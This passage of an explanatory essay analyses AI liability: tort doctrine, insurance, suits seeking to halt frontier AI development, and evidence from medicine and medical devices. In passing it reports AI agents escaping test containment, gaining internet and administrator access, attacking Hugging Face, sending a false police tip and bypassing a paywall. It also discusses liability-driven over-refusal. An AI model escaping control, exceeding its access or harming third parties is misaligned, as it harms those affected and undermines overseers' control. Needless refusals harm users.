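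This would remove most of the reward for superficial patches and give companies the strongest reason to prevent accidents that only a safer system would prevent. However, if every small accident had a cheap patch, no case would lead to a large award, and companies could again ignore the catastrophic risk. The jury would also have to estimate a second number that may be as uncertain as the 0.2%.

### Negligence and strict liability

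In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024), the paper Weil was responding to, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung say they think ordinary negligence law already covers much of this. A developer must take reasonable care not to injure anyone it foreseeably puts at risk, or damage their property, whether or not they are its customers. One of the paper's hypothetical cases anticipated the July attack by two years. Researchers ask a model to write a computer worm as a test, and the worm escapes and damages millions of machines. In another, a user tells an agent to make money and it breaks into bank accounts. They consider it plausible that the developer would be liable in both cases.

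They also think a developer could be liable if its careless safeguards let a criminal misuse its model. Developers often argue that they could not have foreseen the crime, but this is harder to argue when their own executives have warned about such misuse.

Courts also treat a failure to follow industry standards as strong evidence of negligence. OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, that "structured safety documentation should be required" before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Frontier models are the most capable ones, and reinforcement learning is the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. If other developers adopt the practice, a plaintiff could cite it as evidence that a developer who trained without such documentation was negligent.

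Van der Merwe and colleagues would still choose regulation over lawsuits if they had to pick one. A victim may never learn that AI was involved in a crime, and a case can take years. Even when a victim wins, judges sometimes limit liability they regard as "enormous" or "indeterminate".

Weil wants strict liability instead of negligence. Negligence law requires developers only to follow established precautions, and nobody yet knows how to make highly capable AI reliably safe. A developer could therefore follow every standard practice, run a large risk and owe nothing. If it had to pay for the harm it caused however careful it had been, it would have a reason to look for better methods. Courts would also not have to decide what counts as reasonable care in a technical field.

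A common objection is that strict liability would discourage useful inventions. Suppose a medical model would earn its developer $10 million and bring patients another $50 million in benefits that the developer cannot charge for. Even with reasonable care, it would cause an expected $20 million in harm to other people. Under strict liability, the developer would expect to lose $10 million and would not release the model, even though society would be $40 million better off with it. Under negligence, a careful developer would release it. Weil replies that governments should reward the benefits directly, through grants, tax credits or prizes, instead of excusing developers from liability for the harm. In this example, a $15 million prize would make releasing the model profitable.

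Judges may be unwilling to make the change themselves. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that courts are reluctant to extend strict liability to new activities, and rarely apply it to dangerous objects that have left the maker's control. The second objection is weaker for experiments like the one behind the July attack, because OpenAI had not released the models involved to anyone.

### When insurance would reduce the risk

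Weil would also require developers to buy liability insurance, with more cover for more dangerous models. A developer could deploy a model only if an insurer sold it an affordable policy or its investors put up enough money instead. This would give a more cautious insurer a say in the decision, even if the developer's managers thought the danger was imaginary.

As Shavell pointed out, insurance reduces risk only if the insurer can check precautions. Car insurers can draw on records of millions of accidents, but there is no such record for AI catastrophes. An insurer could inspect a data centre's locks fairly easily, but would find it much harder to judge whether a model behaves differently when nobody is testing it.

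The insurer must also stand to lose enough. Suppose that a policy pays at most $10 billion and a model has a 0.2% chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe. The insurer expects to pay

0.002 × $10 billion = $20 million

for that risk, or 1% of the expected harm. It would have more reason to prevent ordinary accidents, which it expects to pay for often. Anthropic told investors on 10 November 2026 that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026).

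Punitive damages for near misses could make premiums reflect some of the risk they otherwise leave out, because insurers would face large claims after small accidents. But California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, does not let insurers cover punitive damages. Weil's two proposals would work together there only if legislators or courts changed that rule.

Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, US nuclear plants must carry insurance, but the law limits what they can owe after an accident. Weil opposes copying this limit for AI. He argues that regulators know how to make a nuclear plant safe, so it matters less that its owner does not bear the full cost of a disaster. He wants AI developers to bear that cost because it is their main reason to find out how to prevent a disaster.

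### The suit to stop frontier development

On 12 November 2026 four nonprofits asked a San Francisco court to bar Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX from developing or deploying more capable AI systems, and from letting AI conduct or direct research into such systems by itself, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026). The nonprofits were the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative, the Alliance for Secure AI and Public Citizen, which had demanded Sora's withdrawal a year earlier.

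They sued under California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. A plaintiff can use it to enforce other laws, in this case partly the law of public nuisance. The nonprofits name five practices as unlawful, Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports:

- letting AI systems improve themselves repeatedly
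- developing AI that matches or surpasses human intelligence
- deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks
- deploying systems that hack other people's computers
- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control

The law is well suited to harms that have not happened yet, because a judge can stop a company that "proposes to engage" in unfair competition. Private plaintiffs cannot get damages under the law, so the main risk to companies is an injunction.

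Like the Raines, the nonprofits first have to show that they lost money or property. They say they had to divert resources from other planned work to deal with the dangers of AI (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). The California Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), ruling that an organisation can count what it spends on responding to a practice that threatens its existing mission, but not what it spends on the lawsuit. The argument would probably fail in federal court, because the US Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that an organisation cannot "spend its way into standing".

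The nonprofits must then prove that the practices are unlawful or unfair. A public nuisance has to interfere substantially and unreasonably with something the public shares, such as its health, and judges weigh the harm against the activity's usefulness. The companies can cite AI's many uses in medicine and science, while the nonprofits can cite the July attack and reports that developers were investigating thousands of other incidents in which models had acted without human intervention.

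The Irreplaceable Education Fund and its allies also rely heavily on the companies' own warnings. They quote Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as putting the chance that AI goes "really, really badly" at about 25%. Such statements make it hard for a company to argue later that nobody could have foreseen a disaster. That gives executives a reason to disclose less, which is the effect Ramakrishnan fears.

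Even if the nonprofits prove all this, the judge would have to write an order that a court can supervise. Judge Lee refused to bar the use of the music publishers' lyrics in Claude's training partly because she saw no manageable way to enforce such an order. "More capable" is harder to define than a catalogue of songs. A model might be better at mathematics and no better at hacking, and someone would have to decide whether that made it more capable. An order against releasing systems that break into other people's computers would be much easier to justify, but it would not restrict most frontier development.

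Meta declined to comment on the suit and the other companies did not immediately respond, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). No court appears to have ruled on the request by early December.

Public officials have asked for similar orders. In September, Florida asked a judge for a temporary injunction that would stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails and keep minors off ChatGPT (Stan (2026), in *Stop calling it safe*). Iowa and seven other states sued OpenAI in October, seeking to bar it from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that those models share human values.

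California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the July attack under the same law as the nonprofits, but he does not have to show that he lost money. He can also seek civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. The California Attorney General says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted each loss of control as one violation, the maximum for 80 of them would be

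80 × $2,500 = $200,000

which would not deter a company of OpenAI's size. A court could count the violations differently, but an injunction would probably matter more.

### Two slowdowns without a court order

OpenAI paused some of its frontier training in August 2026 after an unreleased model escaped from its isolated test environment (Heath 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). On 20 September, another research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*.

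Beaumont (2026) reports in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that, during the pause, OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". It also delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said this version "didn't quite meet the bar", because the company still had to balance the model's greater persistence against unauthorised behaviour.

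OpenAI now runs frontier training without live internet access and has its strongest models continually test the containment. A central system can stop a training job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. These changes go further than most fixes that followed private suits, because they affect how OpenAI develops every frontier model. But outsiders cannot easily check them, and no judge can hold OpenAI to them.

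Anthropic announced its own delay on 30 November. It postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data. Amodei wrote that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes his statement that the delay "was not due to any safety or security incidents".

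Amodei considers a six-week delay very substantial, because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development.

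| Date in 2026 | Suits and officials | OpenAI and Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 June | Florida sues OpenAI | |
| July | | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face |
| August | | OpenAI pauses some frontier training |
| 20 September | | OpenAI pauses again after another escape |
| 28 September | News of Florida's request for an injunction | OpenAI delays GPT-6.1 Astra |
| 29 September | White House meeting with AI executives | |
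| 1 October | | OpenAI ends its pause |
| 14 October | Eight states sue OpenAI | |
| 12 November | Four nonprofits sue five developers | |
| 30 November | | Anthropic announces its delay |

### Danger, regulation or fear of lawsuits

Florida's request for an injunction cannot explain why OpenAI stopped training in September. *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026) reported the request on 28 September, eight days after the pause began. But OpenAI's spokesman mentioned the pause when he responded to Florida, so it was useful to the company in the dispute.

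The danger itself is a better explanation for why OpenAI stopped than fear of other suits. OpenAI stopped because a model had just escaped, and its agents had also attacked the company. The California Attorney General alleges that swarms of them gained administrator-level access to critical OpenAI systems, which the company would want to prevent even if nobody sued. Fear of other suits may also have played a part, since OpenAI could hardly have called another attack unforeseeable after the one in July, and a jury might have regarded it as reckless.

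OpenAI was also under pressure from its own staff. Nine days before the pause, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that Altman had discussed a voluntary slowdown at a staff meeting, after resignations and public warnings from former researchers. OpenAI was also short of computing power and had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. A training pause could have eased the shortage, though OpenAI gave safety as its reason.

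The reasons for Anthropic's delay are harder to separate. The complaint by the Irreplaceable Education Fund and its allies cites October reports that Anthropic's models had sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police and got past a paywall to reach Georgia's vote counts, but Amodei says no incident caused the delay. The nonprofits sued 18 days before the announcement, but a six-week delay would do little to satisfy plaintiffs who want development to stop. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) gives more support to regulation as a motive. It proposes laws that would require risk assessments, audits and limits on speed, and presents Anthropic's actions as showing that it believes in those principles.

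A company that acts first may also hope to influence the law in its favour. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, criticised a leaked bill that Anthropic had circulated in October. He thought the bill was much weaker than a rival proposal, the FRONTIER Act, and might make a dangerous model harder to block. This is a reason to doubt that Anthropic wants the strictest rules available. But the delay was more than a gesture, because it also gave Anthropic's competitors time to catch up.

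Amodei describes another pressure that does not depend on courts or legislators. Some people join Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. Those companies usually become much more interested in the practice, he writes. Skilled researchers can change employers, much as ChatGPT's users could have switched chatbots over the flattering update, but losing a researcher hurts a company far more than losing a user.

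AI companies can also be sued for slowing down. Customers from two states have filed an antitrust suit arguing that Google, SpaceX, OpenAI and Anthropic broke competition law by publicly agreeing to slow down together, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. Paying customers can at least argue that they got a worse product for their money, while someone whom the next model might endanger has no loss to show yet. The antitrust risk is greatest when companies act together, so Anthropic can delay its own model without much legal risk but would need to be more careful about agreeing on a delay with its rivals.

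### The SAFE AI Act's liability clause

The SAFE AI Act, a draft federal law, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). This would help a company in the position of Hugging Face, whose systems were attacked by another company's agents. An arbitration clause would seldom stop such a company from suing in court.

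The clause would be less useful to families like the Raines, because Adam used ChatGPT himself. It might not cover deliberate misuse either. If a model helped a terrorist with a weapon, a court would have to decide whether the model's action was "unintended" when the user wanted it but the developer did not.

Liability for what a model has done also does not solve the problem of very large harms. Other parts of the draft are better suited to that problem, since they would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

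Representative Lori Trahan has proposed a separate bill, the CLAIM Act, that would also make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Neither proposal is law, and the SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft with one Republican backer. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start, which is longer than the roughly 15 months OpenAI needed to get from GPT-5 to GPT-6.2 Astra.

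## Does liability draw effort away from other harms? Evidence from medicine and devices

Lawsuits could make other harms worse if they take up engineers and money that would otherwise have gone into preventing dangers nobody can sue over. Companies may fix the harms they are sued over first without this happening. For example, OpenAI restricted film characters in Sora within three days while its safeguards against fake news footage stayed weak, but it might have neglected those safeguards anyway. To show that lawsuits divert effort, we would need to know how much effort the neglected harm would have received without the legal threat.

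AI companies generally do not publish how many people work on each harm, so the best evidence comes from medicine and medical devices. Researchers in those fields have decades of records and can compare people and products under different liability rules.

### Holmström and Milgrom's model of divided effort

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published the standard model of this problem in 1991. A worker divides effort between two tasks, and the employer can measure only one of them well. Paying for the measured task makes the worker do more of it. If both tasks use the same working hours, the worker does less of the other. A teacher whose pay depends on test scores, for example, may spend less time encouraging pupils' curiosity. An employer who cares about both tasks may therefore do better to pay a fixed wage. But if work on the measured task makes the other easier, paying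 for the measured task increases work on both.

Courts resemble that employer, because they punish some harms and rarely see others. Suppose that ten engineers work on a chatbot's safety. Some stop it from reciting song lyrics, over which publishers can sue, and the rest stop it from giving poor medical advice, over which few people do. The harm they prevent grows with the square root of their number, so each extra engineer helps less than the last. The company chooses x, the number working on lyrics, to maximise

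a√x + b√(10 − x)

where a and b reflect how much the company gains from preventing each harm. If a and b are equal, five engineers work on each. If a lawsuit doubles a, the company assigns eight to lyrics and leaves two on medical advice. The team then prevents

1 − √(2/5) ≈ 37%

less of the harm from medical advice than before.

That result depends on the team's size being fixed. If five engineers on each problem was the right number at the going wage, and the company can hire more at that wage, it will expand the lyrics group to 20 and leave the other five where they are.

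Sometimes one fix reduces both harms. Suppose the lawsuit is about false accusations against real people, and ten engineers are training the model to admit when it does not know something, which also prevents invented medical facts. If the company cared equally about the two harms before the suit, and the suit doubles its gain from preventing false accusations, the total gain from the fix rises by half. The company expands the team to 22 or 23 engineers and prevents 50% more of both harms.

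| Situation | Engineers before the suit | Engineers after the suit | Harm prevented where nobody sues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate fixes, fixed team | 5 and 5 | 8 and 2 | 37% less |
| Separate fixes, company can hire | 5 and 5 | 20 and 5 | No change |
| One fix for both, company can hire | 10 | 22 or 23 | 50% more |

AI companies probably fall between the first two rows. Experienced safety researchers are scarce, so a company cannot double its team of them in a month, but it can hire more over a few years. A lawsuit also takes up lawyers' time, which would not have gone into safety research.

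A company will choose the shared fix only if no easier fix removes the legal threat. Blocking Brian Hood's name took OpenAI far less work than teaching ChatGPT not to guess would have. Such a filter does little for anyone else and can hide a warning of a larger danger, but it takes few engineers away from other work.

### Military patients who could not sue

Doctors who fear lawsuits may order tests that protect them more than they help the patient, a habit known as defensive medicine. It is hard to measure because nearly all American patients can sue. In *Defensive Medicine*, Frakes and Gruber (2019) found an exception in the US military. Active-duty personnel could not sue over careless treatment by military doctors on a base. Their families and military retirees could, and so could anyone the military sent to a civilian hospital.

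The two economists used records from 2003 to 2013 on a system with nearly 12 million patients. They compared the care that active-duty patients received on and off base, then subtracted the corresponding difference for patients who could sue in both places. For example, if active-duty patients received 12% less care on base and the others received 7% less, the inability to sue would account for about 5 percentage points. The subtraction removes any difference between military and civilian hospitals that affects both groups equally. In a second test, they studied the closure of some base hospitals, which moved active-duty patients to places where they could sue.

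NBER's *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018) found by both methods that spending was about 5% lower on hospital inpatients who could not sue. These patients also had 22% less diagnostic testing. The researchers found no increase in deaths or readmissions among them, but active-duty personnel are healthier than most people, so a small increase in deaths would be hard to detect. Military doctors are also more likely to receive a salary, whereas many civilian doctors earn more when they provide more care.

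This is fairly good evidence that liability makes doctors too cautious, especially with precautions that leave a record. A test result in a patient's file can help the doctor in court. A warning that a chatbot makes mistakes can help its developer in the same way, as it did when Mark Walters sued OpenAI. Developers therefore probably have a similar reason to add too many warnings and refusals. These cost a developer much less than a scan costs a hospital. They harm users more than developers, because users get less useful answers.

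The study is weaker evidence of diversion because Frakes and Gruber did not find that hospitals neglected other patients to cover the cost of the extra tests.

### Births under different liability rules

Liability seems to have improved care in another branch of medicine, obstetrics. Currie and MacLeod (2006), in *First Do No Harm?*, studied US births from 1989 to 2001, when 25 states changed their injury laws. Some capped damages for pain and suffering, which reduced what insurers might have to pay for a doctor's carelessness and made suits less attractive to lawyers.

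Other states limited joint and several liability, often called the "deep pockets" rule, which lets a patient who wins against several defendants collect all the damages from any one of them, even one only slightly to blame. The reforms that Currie and MacLeod studied allowed this only if that defendant was responsible for at least half the harm.

The two reforms should have opposite effects on how careful doctors are. In a simplified form of Currie and MacLeod's model, a doctor's expected liability is

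λ × (cost of her own errors) + (1 − λ) × (cost of the hospital's errors)

where λ shows how closely her liability follows her own conduct. Suppose that her errors would lead to $10,000 in expected damages, and that she could halve them with extra effort worth $3,000 to her. If λ is 0.5, the effort saves her only $2,500 and she does not make it. If a reform raises λ to 0.9, it saves her $4,500 and she does. A cap on damages works the other way, because it lowers the cost of her errors.

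The births followed this pattern:

| Outcome | After a cap on damages for pain and suffering | After a limit on joint liability |
|---|---|---|
| Caesarean sections | About 5% more | About 7% fewer |
| Preventable complications | About 6% more | About 13% fewer |
| Newborns in poor condition (low Apgar score) | No clear effect | No clear effect |

If fear of lawsuits had been the main reason for unnecessary Caesareans, the caps should have reduced them. Currie and MacLeod suggest that doctors performed many of them because they took less time than an ordinary delivery and paid roughly twice as much. On this explanation, greater fear of being sued for their own errors discouraged doctors from performing them.

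The reforms had no effect on complications that a doctor cannot prevent, such as a baby in the breech position, so the results are less likely to reflect a general change in mothers' health. Most of the laws also covered injuries of all kinds, so legislators probably did not pass them in response to trends in childbirth.

Other researchers disagree about how much liability improves care. Yang, Studdert and Subramanian (2012), in *Does Tort Law Improve the Health of Newborns, or Miscarry?*, found no link between adverse birth outcomes and either these reforms or the price of doctors' liability insurance. Currie and MacLeod consider insurance prices a poor measure of doctors' fear of liability, since an insurer charges careful and careless obstetricians in the same area the same amount. This objection does not explain why Yang and colleagues also found no link with the reforms. Neither study,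 however, found that the reforms changed the health of newborns. Zabinski and Black, in *The Deterrent Effect of Tort Law*, looked at hospital care more broadly and found that some non-fatal safety problems became more common after states capped damages.

The lesson about joint liability plausibly applies to AI. A developer often shares responsibility with a business that builds an app on its model, much as a doctor shares it with a hospital. If victims can always collect their full damages from the richer developer, the app's maker has less reason to be careful. But matching liability to each company's conduct would be difficult when neither can explain exactly why the model gave a harmful answer.

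### Implant makers who lost their suppliers

Lawsuits over one product can also damage products that nobody has sued over. In the 1980s Vitek was the leading American maker of jaw implants. The implants began to break up inside patients, and Vitek went bankrupt in June 1990. More than 1,600 patients and spouses then sued the chemical company DuPont, which had supplied about five cents' worth of material for each implant and earned a few thousand dollars in total from the implants. DuPont won every case that went to trial, but the litigation took ten years and cost more than $40 million.

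DuPont stopped selling materials for any permanent implant, including heart valves, and other suppliers also left the market. In an industry survey, about 60% of suppliers were unwilling to sell to implant makers, mainly because they feared lawsuits.

Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, measured the effect using patents applied for between 1985 and 1995. They compared implants with other medical devices, leaving out jaw and breast implants, the products at the centre of the lawsuits. After 1990, implant patents fell by 36% relative to patents for the other devices. American companies' implant patents also fell relative to those of foreign companies, which could more easily buy materials elsewhere. This suggests that the shortage of materials, and not just a loss of demand for implants, caused much of the fall. They estimated the cost of the lost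 devices at $4.1 billion a year or more, without subtracting any benefit from avoiding dangerous ones.

Their model explains why a supplier would leave instead of raising its price. Suppose that l is the expected legal cost of each unit, as a share of the most any implant maker would pay for it. The supplier's best possible profit from implants is then proportional to

(1 − l)²

If l is 0.5, the supplier loses three quarters of that profit. If l is 1 or more, no price makes the market worth serving. DuPont could leave at little cost because it sold nearly all of its materials to other industries.

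Congress protected suppliers from most such suits in 1998, if they did not design or make the implants. Implant patents began to recover gradually four or five years later.

Galasso and Luo suggest that the same could happen in AI and robotics, where many small companies depend on a few large suppliers. A developer might refuse to let start-ups use its model for mental health apps, because an injured user would sue the developer if the start-up had no money. Start-ups could switch to another developer's model or a freely available one more easily than implant makers could replace DuPont's materials. An AI developer also shapes its product's behaviour much more than DuPont shaped a jaw implant, so exempting the developer from liability would remove a more useful incentive to take care.

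### Device makers during litigation

The implant study concerns a supplier that left a market, not a company that moved its own staff. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024) comes closer to testing whether liability diverts a company's effort. It follows 45 leading device companies from 1995 to 2020 and divides their products into 2,089 narrow categories, such as artificial pulmonary heart valves. Patients filed more than 215,000 cases against 16 of the companies. Federal judges grouped these cases by product, much as a California judge grouped the ChatGPT suits.

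The economists counted companies' applications to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell new medical devices. In a category where patients sued a company at some point, the company had a 37% chance of applying in a year without litigation. During litigation the chance fell by about 40%, to roughly 22%. It recovered around two years after the litigation ended. Companies that patients had not sued also introduced fewer devices in those categories, though the drop was smaller.

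Galasso and Luo found no drop in new devices in the sued companies' other categories, even those that used similar technology, and no slowdown in the companies' patenting. If the suits had taken money and attention from the whole company, its output in those categories should have fallen too. This is the best available evidence against broad diversion, but it comes from large companies that could afford both lawyers and engineers. Counts of new devices also don't show whether a company neglected other faults in the devices it already sold.

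The suits seem to have made devices safer. Reports about devices introduced during or after litigation were less likely to involve deaths or injuries, and companies filed more safety-related patents.

However, the same litigation may have delayed safer designs for years, which complicates the claim that companies first fix the harms they are sued over. Cases took about seven years on average, and companies worried that a jury would treat a new design as an admission that the old one was defective. US evidence rules limit that use of a redesign, but states differ and lawyers can find other ways to bring it up. Workday has not announced any change while Derek Mobley's suit continues, which would fit this pattern. But OpenAI introduced parental controls a month after the Raines sued. It could update ChatGPT without asking a regulator or replacing implanted devices, so litigation probably delays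 software fixes less.

### When it pays not to know

Device companies also faced more suits when the public knew more about their products' faults. From 1999 to 2019 the FDA let makers of certain devices report problems to an unpublished database, which received 5.8 million reports. Galasso and Luo found that public reports about a device made suits more likely, while the unpublished reports made no difference.

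Liability can give a company a reason not to look for dangers in its products. The law professor Wendy Wagner made this argument about chemicals and other toxic products in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* (1997). A victim normally has to prove that the product caused her illness, which may require years of research. If the manufacturer never does the research and nobody else can afford it, she will probably lose.

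Suppose a company has already sold a product with a 20% chance of being dangerous. If it is dangerous, the victims' losses come to $500 million. The victims have a 5% chance of proving their case without a study and an 80% chance with one.

No study: 0.20 × 0.05 × $500 million = **$5 million**

Study: 0.20 × 0.80 × $500 million = **$80 million**

The study would raise the company's expected liability by $75 million, not counting the cost of the research. The study could also save many lives if the company then changed the product, but the company would still owe damages for what it had already sold.

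Wagner (2004) argues that regulation can further discourage companies from investigating their own harms, because doing so risks additional regulation. She also argues that companies with a lot to lose pay to discredit other people's research. Her *When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm* (2022) proposes that liability rules require companies to investigate widespread harms they may be causing. It builds on legal scholar Alexandra Lahav's "knowledge remedy," under which a company would have to produce or pay for the missing research.

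Negligence law already gives companies some reason to test their products, because a court can find that a careful company would have done so. But the victim still has to show what the test would have found.

Wagner's argument fits some AI harms much better than others. The Raines could read their son's conversations with ChatGPT, so they could sue without OpenAI first running a study. A rejected job applicant needs statistics, and so would someone who claimed that chatbots make people lonelier over several years. The outside analysis that Workday published left out age, which is consistent with Workday not wanting to know, although New York City's audit rules do not require data on age either.

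OpenAI has published some results that hurt it. Its own tests showed that GPT-4o was less safe in longer conversations, and the Raines' lawyers used this against the company. While the family was suing it, OpenAI also published its estimate of how many users showed signs of suicidal planning. So fear of liability did not stop OpenAI from doing or publishing this research. But we cannot tell from published results how many studies a company avoided.

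US school districts have made a clearer allegation against Meta. In a court filing that became public in November 2025, they alleged that Meta ended a study in 2020 after people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression and loneliness. Meta said it stopped because the study's method was flawed. Even if the school districts are right, Meta may have feared bad publicity more than lawsuits.

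The public learned these details because of a lawsuit. Lawsuits against tobacco companies also exposed millions of internal documents, and a court can force a company to preserve evidence, as OpenAI had to preserve users' chats. But a court cannot obtain a study that nobody carried out, so lawsuits are better at revealing what a company already knows than at making it find out more.

### Liability and the profits that pay for safety

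Liability could also reduce safety work by making the whole business less profitable. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a developer that sells a language model to several competing businesses. Both the developer and the businesses can pay for extra safety training. A business's cost per unit of output is

a + b/n^β

where n is the amount of safety training data, β determines how quickly more data reduces accidents, and b is the size of the accident costs that training can reduce. The remaining cost, a, stays the same however much training anyone pays for.

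The reason to invest in safety grows with (1 − a − w) × b, where w is the cost of running the model. The first factor reflects how profitable the business is, and the second how much training can save. If the law also makes the developer liable for accidents, this becomes

(1 − a − a′ − w) × (b + b′)

where a′ is the part of the new liability that training cannot reduce and b′ is the part it can. The new liability therefore raises the second factor but lowers the first.

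Suppose the two factors start at 0.5 and 0.02, so their product is 0.010. If most of the new liability is for accidents that training can prevent, they might become 0.45 and 0.03, with a product of 0.0135. If most of it is for accidents that training cannot prevent, they might become 0.3 and 0.022, with a product of 0.0066. When β is 1 and the businesses do part of the training themselves, total safety investment grows with the square root of the product, so it would rise by 16% in the first case and fall by 19% in the second.

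This seems to conflict with Gabriel Weil's argument that strict liability would push developers to find better safety methods. But developers in Tsoy's model can only buy more of the existing kind of training, not invent new methods. The model also leaves out catastrophic risks, so it is a better guide to liability for toxic answers or bad advice. And large AI developers raise money from investors, so a fall in profits may not reduce their safety budgets immediately.

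Tsoy also finds that moving existing liability from the businesses to the developer would not change how much anyone invests, because the developer would charge higher fees. Real companies may find it much harder to pass on liability this way. DuPont could in theory have charged implant makers for its legal risk, but it left the market. Birth outcomes were also better when each defendant's liability more closely matched its own conduct.

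Tsoy extends the model to several safety problems and assumes that investing in one does not make investing in another more expensive. This assumption rules out the possibility that a lawsuit over song lyrics takes effort away from medical advice, so we cannot use the model to tell whether that happens in practice. A company's staffing records from before and after a lawsuit would be much better evidence, and plaintiffs could ask a court for them.
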